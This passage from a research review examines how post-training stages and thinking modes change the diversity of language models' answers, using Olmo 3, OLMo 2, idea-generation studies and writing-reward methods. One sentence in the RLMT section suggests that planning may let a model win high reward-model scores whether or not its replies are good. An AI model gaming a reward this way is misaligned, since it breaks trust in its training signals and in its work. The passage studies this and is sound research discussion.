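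The longer code run is a weaker test than it first appears. The trained model solved about 66% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in a single attempt, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its answers to open-ended prompts remained nearly as varied as the base model's. But on MBPP, another set of programming problems, its success rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%. The model had probably learned to present its HumanEval answers in the format the test requires, which is a much smaller change than learning to program.

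The later stages of Instruct offer stronger evidence, because reinforcement learning made that model much more capable. *Olmo 3* reports that during reinforcement learning the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, and its score on a test of fresh programming problems rose from 18.8% to 29.5%. Responses to story prompts lost about a tenth of their remaining diversity, and responses to the other open-ended tasks lost less. However, the training mixture included chat prompts, which weakens this evidence. They may have protected the model's open-ended answers, or they may have caused the small loss themselves.

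The developers also used a version of RLVR that should reduce variety less than the simplest kind. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they removed problems that the model already solved more than five times in eight. Chen and colleagues' experiments on overtraining suggest that such problems cause much of the loss of variety. The developers also loosened the limit on how much a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. The results therefore show that a careful recipe can add a lot of accuracy with little loss of variety, but they don't show what a careless recipe would do.

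A comparison at equal accuracy partly answers the objection. With its chain of thought switched off, Think solved about 49% of the MATH algebra problems, the same as RL-Zero's mathematics model, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as far apart as Think's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7, since repeated attempts help less when they contain the same mistakes. Think was not trained to work without its chain of thought, but the comparison does show that RL-Zero's greater variety isn't merely a by-product of lower accuracy.

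RLVR could also have reduced Think's variety indirectly, through one of its teachers. Think was trained on answers from two models, including R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If that training narrowed R1, the narrowing could have passed to Think through SFT, and the stage table would count it as an effect of distillation. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the variety of the teachers' answers. Distillation can also narrow a model without RLVR, because the student learns from a limited set of similar examples. To separate the two effects, someone would have to distil from a teacher before and after its RLVR and compare the students.

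### Switching off the chain of thought

Think's answers might also be similar because its reasoning leads to the same conclusion every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made all three Think checkpoints answer immediately by inserting an empty chain of thought at the start of each reply.

Diversity partly recovered on summaries, although they report that it did not recover on any task. The average distance over three summarisation tasks rose from 0.115 to 0.237, about half of the way back to the base model's 0.361. The summaries also got worse, so some of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles, GPT-4.1 mini had preferred the final Think model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 98% of the time, and this fell to 50%.

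The claim holds up well on the other twelve tasks. The average distance was 0.118 both with and without the chain of thought. Story diversity rose slightly, from 0.199 to 0.245, but was still less than half of the base model's score. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 points on both HumanEval and the geometry problems in MATH.

So for most requests, a user can't restore the lost variety by turning thinking off. This result doesn't show whether thinking helps a model find unusual ideas, which other researchers have tested directly on idea generation.

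### Code, mathematics and format rewards

Each RL-Zero model was rewarded in only one area, so Karouzos and colleagues could also compare rewards. They conclude that more specific rewards narrow a model more. The model rewarded for following checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, kept 99% of the base model's diversity. The model rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88%, and the model rewarded for mathematics fell between the two.

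The ranking is less certain than it looks. The 99% depends heavily on CRUXEval, a code-prediction task where the model's diversity was double the base model's. Without that task, the figure is 93%. The fourth model, rewarded on general prompts, had the least specific reward but kept about 87% by the same calculation, slightly less than the code model.

Two models trained with the same type of reward also differ as much as models trained with different types. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, code and factual questions, the first code model kept 85% of the base model's diversity and the longer code run kept 94%. Half of that gap comes from Alpaca, where the first code model, the instruction model and the general model all lost about half of the average distance between answers, but the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to between 2.0 and 2.1. With only one or two runs for each type of reward,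 these results can't separate the effect of the reward from random variation between runs.

Where RL-Zero did improve noticeably, the type of task may have mattered more. The instruction model's success rate on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements, rose from 45% to 60%, and its correct answers became more varied (the distance between them rose from 0.333 to 0.371). The longer code run also improved on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but its correct answers became less varied (the distance fell from 0.123 to 0.071). A model can follow an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs in many more ways than it can solve a HumanEval problem, because the instruction leaves the subject matter open.

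### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes loses the variety that its mistakes provided, and no one misses it. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of this kind on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the distance between all 16 answers to a problem and then the distance between the correct ones alone, wherever there were at least two. The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is

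share = (drop in distance among correct answers) / (drop in distance among all answers)

On GSM8K, for instance, the distance between all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. By this calculation, 70% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers and 30% was the removal of errors.

The paper's own figures are a little lower for mathematics and vary widely between tasks:

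| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

IFEval is the most informative for open-ended work. If a user asks for five birthday ideas for Priya in exactly 100 words, a program can check the word count but not the ideas, and nearly any set of ideas is acceptable. On tasks like this, most of the variety that training removed was among acceptable answers. Stories and PRISM have no check that separates good answers from bad, so we can't tell how much of the variety lost there was among good answers.

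The HumanEval figure is weak evidence that narrowing on code is harmless. The base model solved so few of these problems that its correct answers are a poor measure of how varied its solutions could be. Up to 30% of the text in the HumanEval problems also appears in the post-training data, so a trained model may be repeating a solution it has seen. The researchers also compared the structure of correct programs directly on MBPP, which overlaps only slightly with the training data. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, but stayed at about 0.9 in the RL-Zero models.

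Because the researchers deleted the chains of thought, their comparison on mathematical problems was also uneven. The base model writes its working as part of its answer, so different routes to a solution count towards its diversity. Think does most of its working in the deleted text, and its final write-up could look much the same whichever route it took. It is a serious possibility that Think still varies its routes, because in Zhou and Li's study an OLMo-3 model trained with SFT and DPO varied its calculations as much as a Qwen model that hadn't yet had RLVR. The 62% loss at SFT may therefore overstate how far Think's mathematical reasoning narrowed. The deletion doesn't affect the results for stories or advice in the same way, because there users want variety in the final answer.

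### The same comparison in OLMo 2

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026), an independent study, puts the stages in a similar order. It sampled ten answers per prompt from four successive checkpoints of the previous-generation OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters. Unlike Think, OLMo 2 does not write a long chain of thought.

They measured diversity without embeddings. A separate language model reads the answers one after another, and if the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. The score is

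diversity = C × aₙ

where aₙ is how surprising the last answer remains after the others, in bits per byte of text, and C is a measure of how plausible each answer is by itself. Without C, random strings of letters would get the highest score.

| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (requests that invite varied answers) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

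SFT accounts for 76% of the total drop in variety on general requests and 63% on NoveltyBench. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and RLVR for no more than 5%. OLMo 2's answers also narrowed sharply at SFT, so copying a reasoning model's chains of thought can't be the only way SFT reduces variety. Learning to sound like a helpful assistant may be enough to narrow a model's answers.

The score falls when each answer becomes more predictable in style, even if the answers are no more alike in content. It was also less accurate than embedding distance on sets of texts with known high or low diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, so they compared only the openings of longer replies. But measures based on embeddings and on word sequences agreed with their score on the same answers, and the score's faults differ from those of the distances used for Olmo 3.

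Other work also suggests that the stages before RLVR reduce variety. It measures the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that alignment training typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), found that Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary aligned models at every answer length compared. The distilled models had no RLVR of their own.

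*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT reduces variety of meaning more in larger models, so the 62% and 38% losses from one 7-billion-parameter family may not apply to the much larger models most people use.

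## Tests with thinking switched on and off in idea generation

Two large studies published in 2026 compared the research ideas that models produce with more and with less thinking, and their results seem to conflict.

### More effort, ideas further apart

*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers more than 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks. The prompts used keywords from LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that gives a model a single scientific keyword and asks for a research idea. *Evaluating LLMs’ Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024) introduced the benchmark.

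The embedding distance between ideas for the same keyword was 13% to 36% greater at high effort than at low effort. Language models' ratings of the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity did not differ detectably. The findings held across three embedding models and two judge models.

The ideas were further apart with more thinking, which suggests that thinking doesn't always push a model towards a single answer. The study doesn't establish whether the extra distance reflects differences that would matter to a scientist.

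### Thinking on, fewer types of idea

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied what kind of idea a model proposes. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, they found four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave a model their titles and abstracts, and asked for a new idea. They then compared the model's idea with the human one in the published paper.

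Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then assigned every idea one of seven types of opportunity and one of seven types of method. The opportunity might be a missing explanation, a contradiction or a shortage of evidence. A "bridge" idea is based on the claim that two bodies of work are disconnected and should be joined, while a "synthesis" method joins existing approaches. The model's labels for 150 papers agreed well with those of two of the researchers, but the team had used the same papers to refine the categories.

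The spread over types is the normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln 7

where p is the share of ideas of each type. It is 0 if every idea has the same type and 1 if all seven types are equally common.

| | Human papers | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge opportunities | 12.1% | 49.7% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.1% |
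| Synthesis methods | 5.1% | 38.7% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| Entropy over opportunities | 0.926 | 0.658 | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.620 |
| Entropy over methods | 0.920 | 0.734 | 0.649 | 0.845 | 0.823 |
| Flagged as superficial combinations | 0.0% | 20.6% | 11.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Raising 7 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of types. For opportunities, thinking reduced this number from 3.6 to 2.5 in Qwen3-8B and from 3.8 to 3.3 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The human papers had 6.1, but that figure is based on the pooled work of thousands of research teams, so it is a demanding standard for a single model.

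With thinking on, Qwen3-8B made the same kind of proposal as with thinking off, but the individual ideas were better. It produced about half as many superficial combinations, and its ideas were slightly more specific.

The task may also encourage bridging. The prompt included several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, and the model might propose more bridges when it thinks just because it follows that instruction more carefully. Chen, Zhao and Cohan saw the same general preference with other wordings, but every version of the task included a group of papers.

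### How both results can hold

Embedding distance depends heavily on what the ideas are about, while entropy over types depends only on the form of their arguments. If a model proposes ten ideas on ten different topics, all of the form "combine A with B", the ideas are far apart in embedding distance, but their entropy over types is zero.

The effort study compared only ideas for the same keyword, so a change of topic can't explain its result. Within one keyword, though, ideas can still grow further apart in meaning without changing type. Asked about coral, a model could propose combining reef surveys with satellite radar, coral genetics with protein models, and reef ecology with underwater sound recording. High effort could increase the distance between such ideas by leading the model to more unusual combinations. Conversely, ten ideas about why coral bleaches in warm water could be close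 in meaning and still cover all seven types, with an entropy of 0.97.

The studies also differ in what they repeated. The effort study drew many ideas from each prompt, which measures sample diversity. Chen, Zhao and Cohan drew one idea from each of thousands of prompts, so their entropy describes a model's habits across prompts. The two are related by

entropy across all prompts = average entropy within a prompt + the part due to differences between prompts

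Thinking can reduce the variety of ideas across prompts while increasing it within each prompt. In an invented example with two prompts, a model without thinking always proposes a bridge for the first and a measurement for the second. Its entropy is zero within each prompt and 1 bit across both. With thinking, it proposes a bridge 80% of the time and a measurement 20% of the time for either prompt. The entropy across both prompts falls to 0.72 bits, but a user who repeats either prompt sees more variety than before.

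The average entropy within a prompt can't exceed the entropy across prompts. On this task, Qwen3-8B's within-prompt average could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.481 with thinking on, and from 0 to 0.658 with thinking off, so the study doesn't show whether thinking raised or lowered the variety of types that one user would see.

### The same measure with a different result

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because another study used embedding distance and found a small decrease. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, mainly investigated how the papers given to a model affect its ideas. They used ten open models to generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, either from the topic alone or from the topic and eight papers. In the main comparison, ideas based on the same papers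 were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas from the topic alone. Pooling ideas from different sets of papers raised diversity by 10.2% to 18.1% for four of the five ways of choosing papers.

The team also ran four models from 2026 with thinking on and off. A language model rated the quality of the ideas from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 5.71 to 6.04 with thinking. Diversity, measured as the average distance between ideas, fell from 0.424 to 0.413. Quality rose in all four models, and diversity fell in all but Gemma 4.

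Those distances pool ideas from different sets of papers. Ideas based on the same set, which are closest to repeated answers to one prompt, probably lost more diversity. The gap between pooled diversity and diversity within a set widened from 0.077 to 0.090 with thinking on, so diversity within a set must have fallen more than pooled diversity, unless the topic-only ideas changed enormously.

The drop in pooled diversity is only 2.6%, and a difference in sampling could explain some of it. With thinking on, the models used a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely next words. The default top-p, used with thinking off, may have allowed more of them. The quality scores are also uncertain, because the judge's ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with those of three PhD students.

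Several differences between the studies could explain why thinking spread ideas out in one and drew them slightly together in the other:

| | Effort study | Chen, Zhao and Cohan | Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three large commercial models | Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four open models with 30 to 35 billion parameters |
| Prompt | One keyword | Four to eight papers | A topic, usually with eight papers |
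| Comparison | Low and high effort | Thinking off and on | Thinking off and on |
| Measure | Embedding distance | Entropy over types | Embedding distance |
| Effect of more thinking | More spread | Less spread | Slightly less spread |

The prompt is a plausible cause. A single keyword leaves almost everything open, and longer thinking gives the model room to generate unusual ideas. When the prompt contains papers, its thinking can stay on those papers and return to the same few connections each time. With thinking on, ideas based on the same papers were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than ideas generated from the topic alone.

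Comparing effort levels is also different from comparing thinking on with thinking off. Suppose the average distance between a model's ideas is 0.40 with thinking off, 0.32 at low effort and 0.39 at high effort. The effort study would find a rise of 22%, while an on/off study at high effort would find a small fall. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, because in part of the effort study, low effort used as much as 100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea than high effort, so the low setting was probably close to no thinking for some models.

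The commercial models may make better use of thinking, although general ability is a poor predictor of performance on this kind of task. *Evaluating LLMs’ Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* reports that, in the original LiveIdeaBench tests, QwQ-32B-preview was about as creative as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, even though Claude had much higher general intelligence scores.

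An experiment that scored the same ideas for both embedding distance and entropy over types could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give the same models both keywords and sets of papers, with thinking off and at each level of effort, and keep the other sampling settings fixed. They would draw perhaps 50 ideas from each prompt. If thinking raised distance but lowered entropy within each prompt, the models would be applying one template to more varied material. If thinking raised both measures with keywords and lowered both with papers, the prompt would be the main cause. None of the three studies reports such an experiment.

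### Searching under constraints and combining fields

Thinking may also help with some creative tasks more than others. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, tested this with programming problems, where running the code shows whether an unusual answer works. Their benchmark has two parts:

- *Exploration*, with 551 problems, takes a problem with a known solution and forbids the technique that the solution used. One problem asks how many hamburgers someone can make with given ingredients and a budget. The usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, so the problem bans it.
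- *Combination*, with 1,308 problems, requires a program that joins methods from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms.

The creativity score multiplies correctness by novelty. In exploration, novelty is the distance from a solution written without the ban. In combination, it is the average distance from the separate programs that went into the problem. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues ran Qwen3 with thinking on and off, thinking clearly improved exploration scores but made almost no difference to combination scores.

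This could be consistent with the finding that thinking made Qwen3-8B propose more combinations, though the two seem to conflict. That study counted how often a model chose to combine things, while *CreativeBench* measures how well a model combines them when the task requires it. Thinking could therefore make a model combine things more often without making the combinations much better. The tasks are too different to establish this, since one is to write research proposals and the other is to write working code.

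The exploration result also doesn't show that thinking makes a model's answers more varied. The temperature was 0.1, so a model would give nearly the same answer every time. The score multiplies success rate by average novelty, so it can rise through correctness alone. A model that solves 20% of problems with an average novelty of 0.5 scores 0.10. If thinking raises its success rate to 40% and lowers its novelty to 0.4, the score rises to 0.16. The result does suggest that a longer search helps when the obvious answer is ruled out. A request for birthday ideas for Priya rules out surprise parties but still allows the picnic.

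### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Users can also get more varied ideas by changing the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. Their standard prompt requests five responses sampled at random from the full range of possible answers. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards rarer ideas.

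The method follows from a theory about preference tuning. People tend to like familiar text, so their ratings may reward a typical answer over an equally good but unusual one. In a set of human ratings called HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered its text more likely. The theory treats the reward as

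reward(y) = true quality(y) + α × ln p_ref(y)

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. With the usual KL penalty, the ideal trained model is then

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y)/β)

If a picnic and an owl walk are equally good ideas, training on human preferences raises the ratio of their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. A 60:40 split becomes 69:31 when α equals β, and 88:12 when α is four times β. A right-or-wrong checker adds no such bias, so the theory explains narrowing from human preferences but does not cover RLVR on mathematics.

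A model narrowed in this way tends to give the most typical response to a request. That response is a picnic when the request is for one birthday idea, and a varied list when the request is for five ideas with probabilities. Models asked to name a US state kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did.

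Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for both, did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

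Models repeat themselves a lot when each idea is requested separately. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 300 research ideas that Claude produced independently amounted to only 56.5 effectively different ones, and producing ideas in batches increased the variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also reports a sharp drop in the diversity of product ideas when each session generated just one. A model writing a single list can see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, but a new session gives it no access to those ideas, however long it thinks.

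The effort study compared verbalized sampling directly with extra thinking. On selected groups of keywords, verbalized sampling at low effort matched or exceeded the embedding diversity of the ordinary prompt at high effort. It used 80% to 100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea, with no detectable decline in quality ratings. By this measure, at least, long thinking is an inefficient way to get more varied ideas.

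Changing the reasoning effort and changing the prompt are not interchangeable, however. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* also examined each idea's nearest neighbours in embedding space, and found that ideas produced by one method could be distinguished from ideas produced by the other. Using both might widen the range of ideas.

How a model uses its thinking probably matters too. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a step-by-step prompt told the model to draft short ideas, revise them to differ more from each other, and then write the final versions. This clearly increased diversity compared with the original GPT-4, and more modestly compared with GPT-4o. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found more varied ideas with a step-by-step prompt, and attributes the gain to less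 fixation, the tendency to get stuck on ideas already in mind. An ordinary thinking mode includes no instruction to look for variety, so a model asked for one good research idea may use its thinking to find the safest one.

### What the switch leaves untested

Changing the thinking setting doesn't undo training, as the test on Olmo 3 Think illustrated. All three models might have produced a much wider range of ideas before RLVR, and high effort might have recovered only part of that range. The rise of 13% to 36% at high effort therefore doesn't show that training left their ideas varied.

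The decrease in Qwen3-8B doesn't show that RLVR caused the narrowing either. Its chains of thought may favour bridges because it learned from examples that did, or because the prompt supplied several papers. To find out, researchers would have to test a model with thinking on and off, both before and after RLVR, and the model would need to be able to write chains of thought at both stages. If RLVR had made the thinking itself more convergent, switching it on would reduce the variety of ideas more after RLVR than before.

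## Training models to reason about open-ended tasks

A chain of thought may be of little use for writing a story or giving advice. Or models may never have learned to use one for such work, because developers have mostly rewarded their thinking for reaching correct answers in mathematics and code. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to train two copies of a model by rewarding good open-ended answers, with only one copy thinking before it answers.

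### Thinking scored by a reward model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen ran this experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) after finding that reasoning models trained on mathematics did poorly at chat. The table compares five versions of Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks graded by language models. WildBench scores replies to real user requests against GPT-4's, from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of replies that the judge prefers to GPT-4's, and Creative Writing v3 grades story chapters out of 100.

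| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Standard chat model | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, no thinking | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, with thinking | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

The mathematics model did much worse than the standard chat model on WildBench, which Bhaskar and colleagues report as poor transfer. But it scored far higher than the base model on all three tests, and slightly higher than the standard chat model on creative writing. Some of the improvement over the base model may come only from learning to reply in a usable format. Training on mathematics was therefore a poor substitute for training on chat, but these scores are no evidence that it made the model's writing worse.

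Their method is called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT):

1. The model learns the format from about 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash plans a reply and then writes it. (The runs in the table skipped this step.)
2. For each of about 7,500 real user requests, the model writes eight chains of thought, each followed by a reply.
3. A reward model trained on people's preferences scores the replies. It does not score the chains of thought.
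4. GRPO uses each reply's score to train both the reply and its chain of thought.

Each control model was first trained on the same Gemini replies with the plans removed, then on the same requests and rewards but without thinking. Across six such pairs, thinking raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3.3 to 8.2 points. Its effect on creative writing ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 4.8, with an average gain of 1.7.

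The best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 44.0 on chat with thinking and 35.8 without. It scored 84.3 on creative writing, compared with 77.8 for GPT-4o. But much of its improvement came from other sources. Reinforcement learning without thinking raised the chat average by 17 points, and imitating Gemini raised the creative writing score from 55.0 to 78.7 before any reinforcement learning.

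With a weaker reward model, Llama-3.1-8B's creative writing score fell more when it trained with thinking (from 75.1 to 63.3) than without (from 75.2 to 71.2). Planning its replies may make a model better at getting high scores from the reward model, whether or not the replies are good.

Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini compare a model's chains of thought from before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model tended to work down a checklist of sections. Afterwards it more often listed the constraints, grouped related ideas and revised earlier parts of its plan. These are plausible habits of a good writer, but the researchers did not measure sample diversity, so the model's outputs could have become more uniform as they improved, as Olmo 3's stories did.

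### Mathematics before chat, or chat before mathematics

Later work combined the two kinds of training in one model. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a checker and on chat with a reward model, in both orders. The model trained on mathematics first scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. The model trained on chat first scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained only on mathematics, but the mathematics training undid much of its progress at chat.

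Cai and colleagues link the difference to token-level entropy, which usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. After mathematics training, the model's entropy on chat prompts stayed lower than that of a model trained only on chat. This is fairly direct evidence that RLVR on mathematics can affect how a model answers other requests. It is weaker evidence about the variety of a model's ideas, because entropy also depends on wording and they did not compare the content of repeated replies.

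Training on chat and mathematics prompts at once produced conflicting updates. Suppose the chat examples would change two weights by (1, 0) and the mathematics examples would change them by (−1, 1). The sum is (0, 1), which does nothing for chat. A technique called gradient surgery removes the part of each change that opposes the other. The changes become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), helps with both. Applying this separately to each component of the network raised average scores by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with ordinary mixed training. At least part of the conflict is therefore avoidable.

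### When the chain of thought disappears

A result from another kind of reward counts against thinking. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, used no judge. They rewarded a chain of thought according to how probable it made a stored reference answer:

reward = ln p(reference answer | prompt, chain of thought)

On mathematics problems with short answers, this approach worked about as well as a right-or-wrong reward. On general requests and long proofs, the chain of thought shrank to almost nothing, and the model did no better than one trained on the reference answers with supervised fine-tuning. Adding a bonus for longer thinking preserved the chain of thought but made the results worse.

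The reward may be the cause, because it treats an open-ended request as if it had one correct answer. Suppose the reference answer for Priya's birthday is equally likely to be a picnic or an owl walk. A model that doesn't think gives each a probability of 0.5 and earns ln 0.5 = −0.69. A model that thinks, settles on one at random, and gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 earns −1.20 on average. Planning a particular answer therefore lowers the reward when the reward depends on guessing someone else's answer, but not when a reward model scores both ideas highly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured accuracy and the probability of reference answers, neither of which shows how much a model's own answers vary.

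### Reflection and revision in writing

The kind of thinking also matters. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much existing models gain from thinking. Switching it on raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 20.9% to 67.3%, but raised its score on WritingBench, which a language model grades, only from 71.2 to 71.8.

Liu and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the steps in several models' chains of thought into five types. On mathematics, the models often checked their answers and backtracked, which helped them reach correct solutions. On writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and rarely went back over their work. Liu and colleagues argue that a model could check some aspects of writing much as it checks a calculation. It can notice a false statement, a repeated point or an ignored instruction, even though questions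 of taste have no right answer.

To teach this habit, they built examples from exchanges between two models:

1. A writer model produces a draft, and a judge model scores it against a rubric (a list of criteria) and gives feedback.
2. The writer model restates the feedback as its own thinking, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revises the draft.
3. The judge scores the new version, and the program keeps the revision only if the score has risen.

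Qwen3-8B was trained on 3,000 of these examples and then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. A judge compared each answer with a high-quality reference, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the full version, answers that won or tied also received the average score of their reflections. Each reflection scored +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final answer, and −1 otherwise.

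| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Imitating only the final revised answers | 76.7 |
| Imitating a larger model's ordinary thinking | 78.8 |
| Imitating reflection and revision | 80.7 |
| Ordinary thinking, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Reflection and revision, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| The same, with reflections also scored | 83.8 |

The full method gained 12 points, of which ordinary thinking followed by reinforcement learning accounted for 8.4. Reflection added 2.0, and scoring the reflections added 1.6 and shortened the chains of thought by 20%. Thinking can therefore help with writing more than the on/off test suggested, though the gain from reflection was modest.

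Only about 30% of the useful revisions on WritingBench fixed a factual error, a logical error or a missed requirement. The rest improved qualities such as clarity, completeness and depth, where the judge's preferences matter more. Keeping only the revisions that one judge prefers could also push every story towards the same style. The main results measure quality, not sample diversity, so they don't show whether this happens.

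### Codenames: a checkable reward for word association

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on the word game Codenames, an approach that relies less on a judge's taste. One player knows which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue. A partner who sees only the board and the clue guesses the targets.

Suppose the targets are "heron", "gull" and "owl", and the other words are "balloon" and "rocket". The clue "flight" fits all five words, while "feather" fits only the targets. Finding a good clue takes divergent thinking to come up with possible links and convergent thinking to choose one that excludes the other words. The reward is

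share of targets guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

If "flight" leads the partner to guess "heron", "gull" and "balloon", the reward is 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. If "feather" leads it to all three targets, the reward is 1. A program calculates the reward, but the result depends on the guesses of a fixed partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also practised guessing from prepared clues. Many different clues can earn the full reward, but there is no bonus for variety, so the theory of RLVR would still predict narrowing.

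The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on 23 measures of creativity. In one test, each model had to write 100 lists of ten words that were as unrelated to each other as possible.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity measures that improved, out of 23 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Different words among the 1,000 listed | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| AIME 2024 problems solved, out of 30 | 13 → 17 | 20 → 21 | 24 → 20 |
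| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 41.4% → 47.0% | 52.5% → 54.5% | 61.1% → 59.1% |

Most of the 8B model's gains were small. For example, its score for longer stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8. Several of the creativity tests, such as choosing the meaning of a metaphor, have a single right answer, so they measure convergent ability. Only the count of different words directly measures sample diversity. It fell by half in the smallest model and by a third in the 4B model, but rose by 9% in the largest.

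Deshpande and colleagues suggest that a model's size determines what it can gain from practising association. Models can solve many easy problems by association alone, so the smaller models could earn more reward by giving precise answers to those. The 8B model could already solve them, and had more to gain from looking for unusual links on hard boards. As support, they report that the 1.7B model's chains of thought grew by 42% across the reasoning tests but by only 13% on problems it had newly learned to solve.

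They call this explanation speculative, and there is a simpler one for the reasoning scores. The smaller models had more room to improve, while the 8B model already solved 24 of the 30 AIME problems. It later solved four fewer, which could be chance. The study also had no control group that trained on a different game, so the gains may come from RLVR in general rather than from word association.

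More thinking did not always help the 8B model. On Connections, a puzzle about sorting 16 words into four groups, its rate of perfect solutions fell from 51% to 47% after training, and it broke the puzzle's rules more often. Thinking was still very useful for this task, since the original and trained models both solved only 27% with thinking off, but the trained model sometimes thought at length and lost track of the rules.

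### Rubrics as rewards

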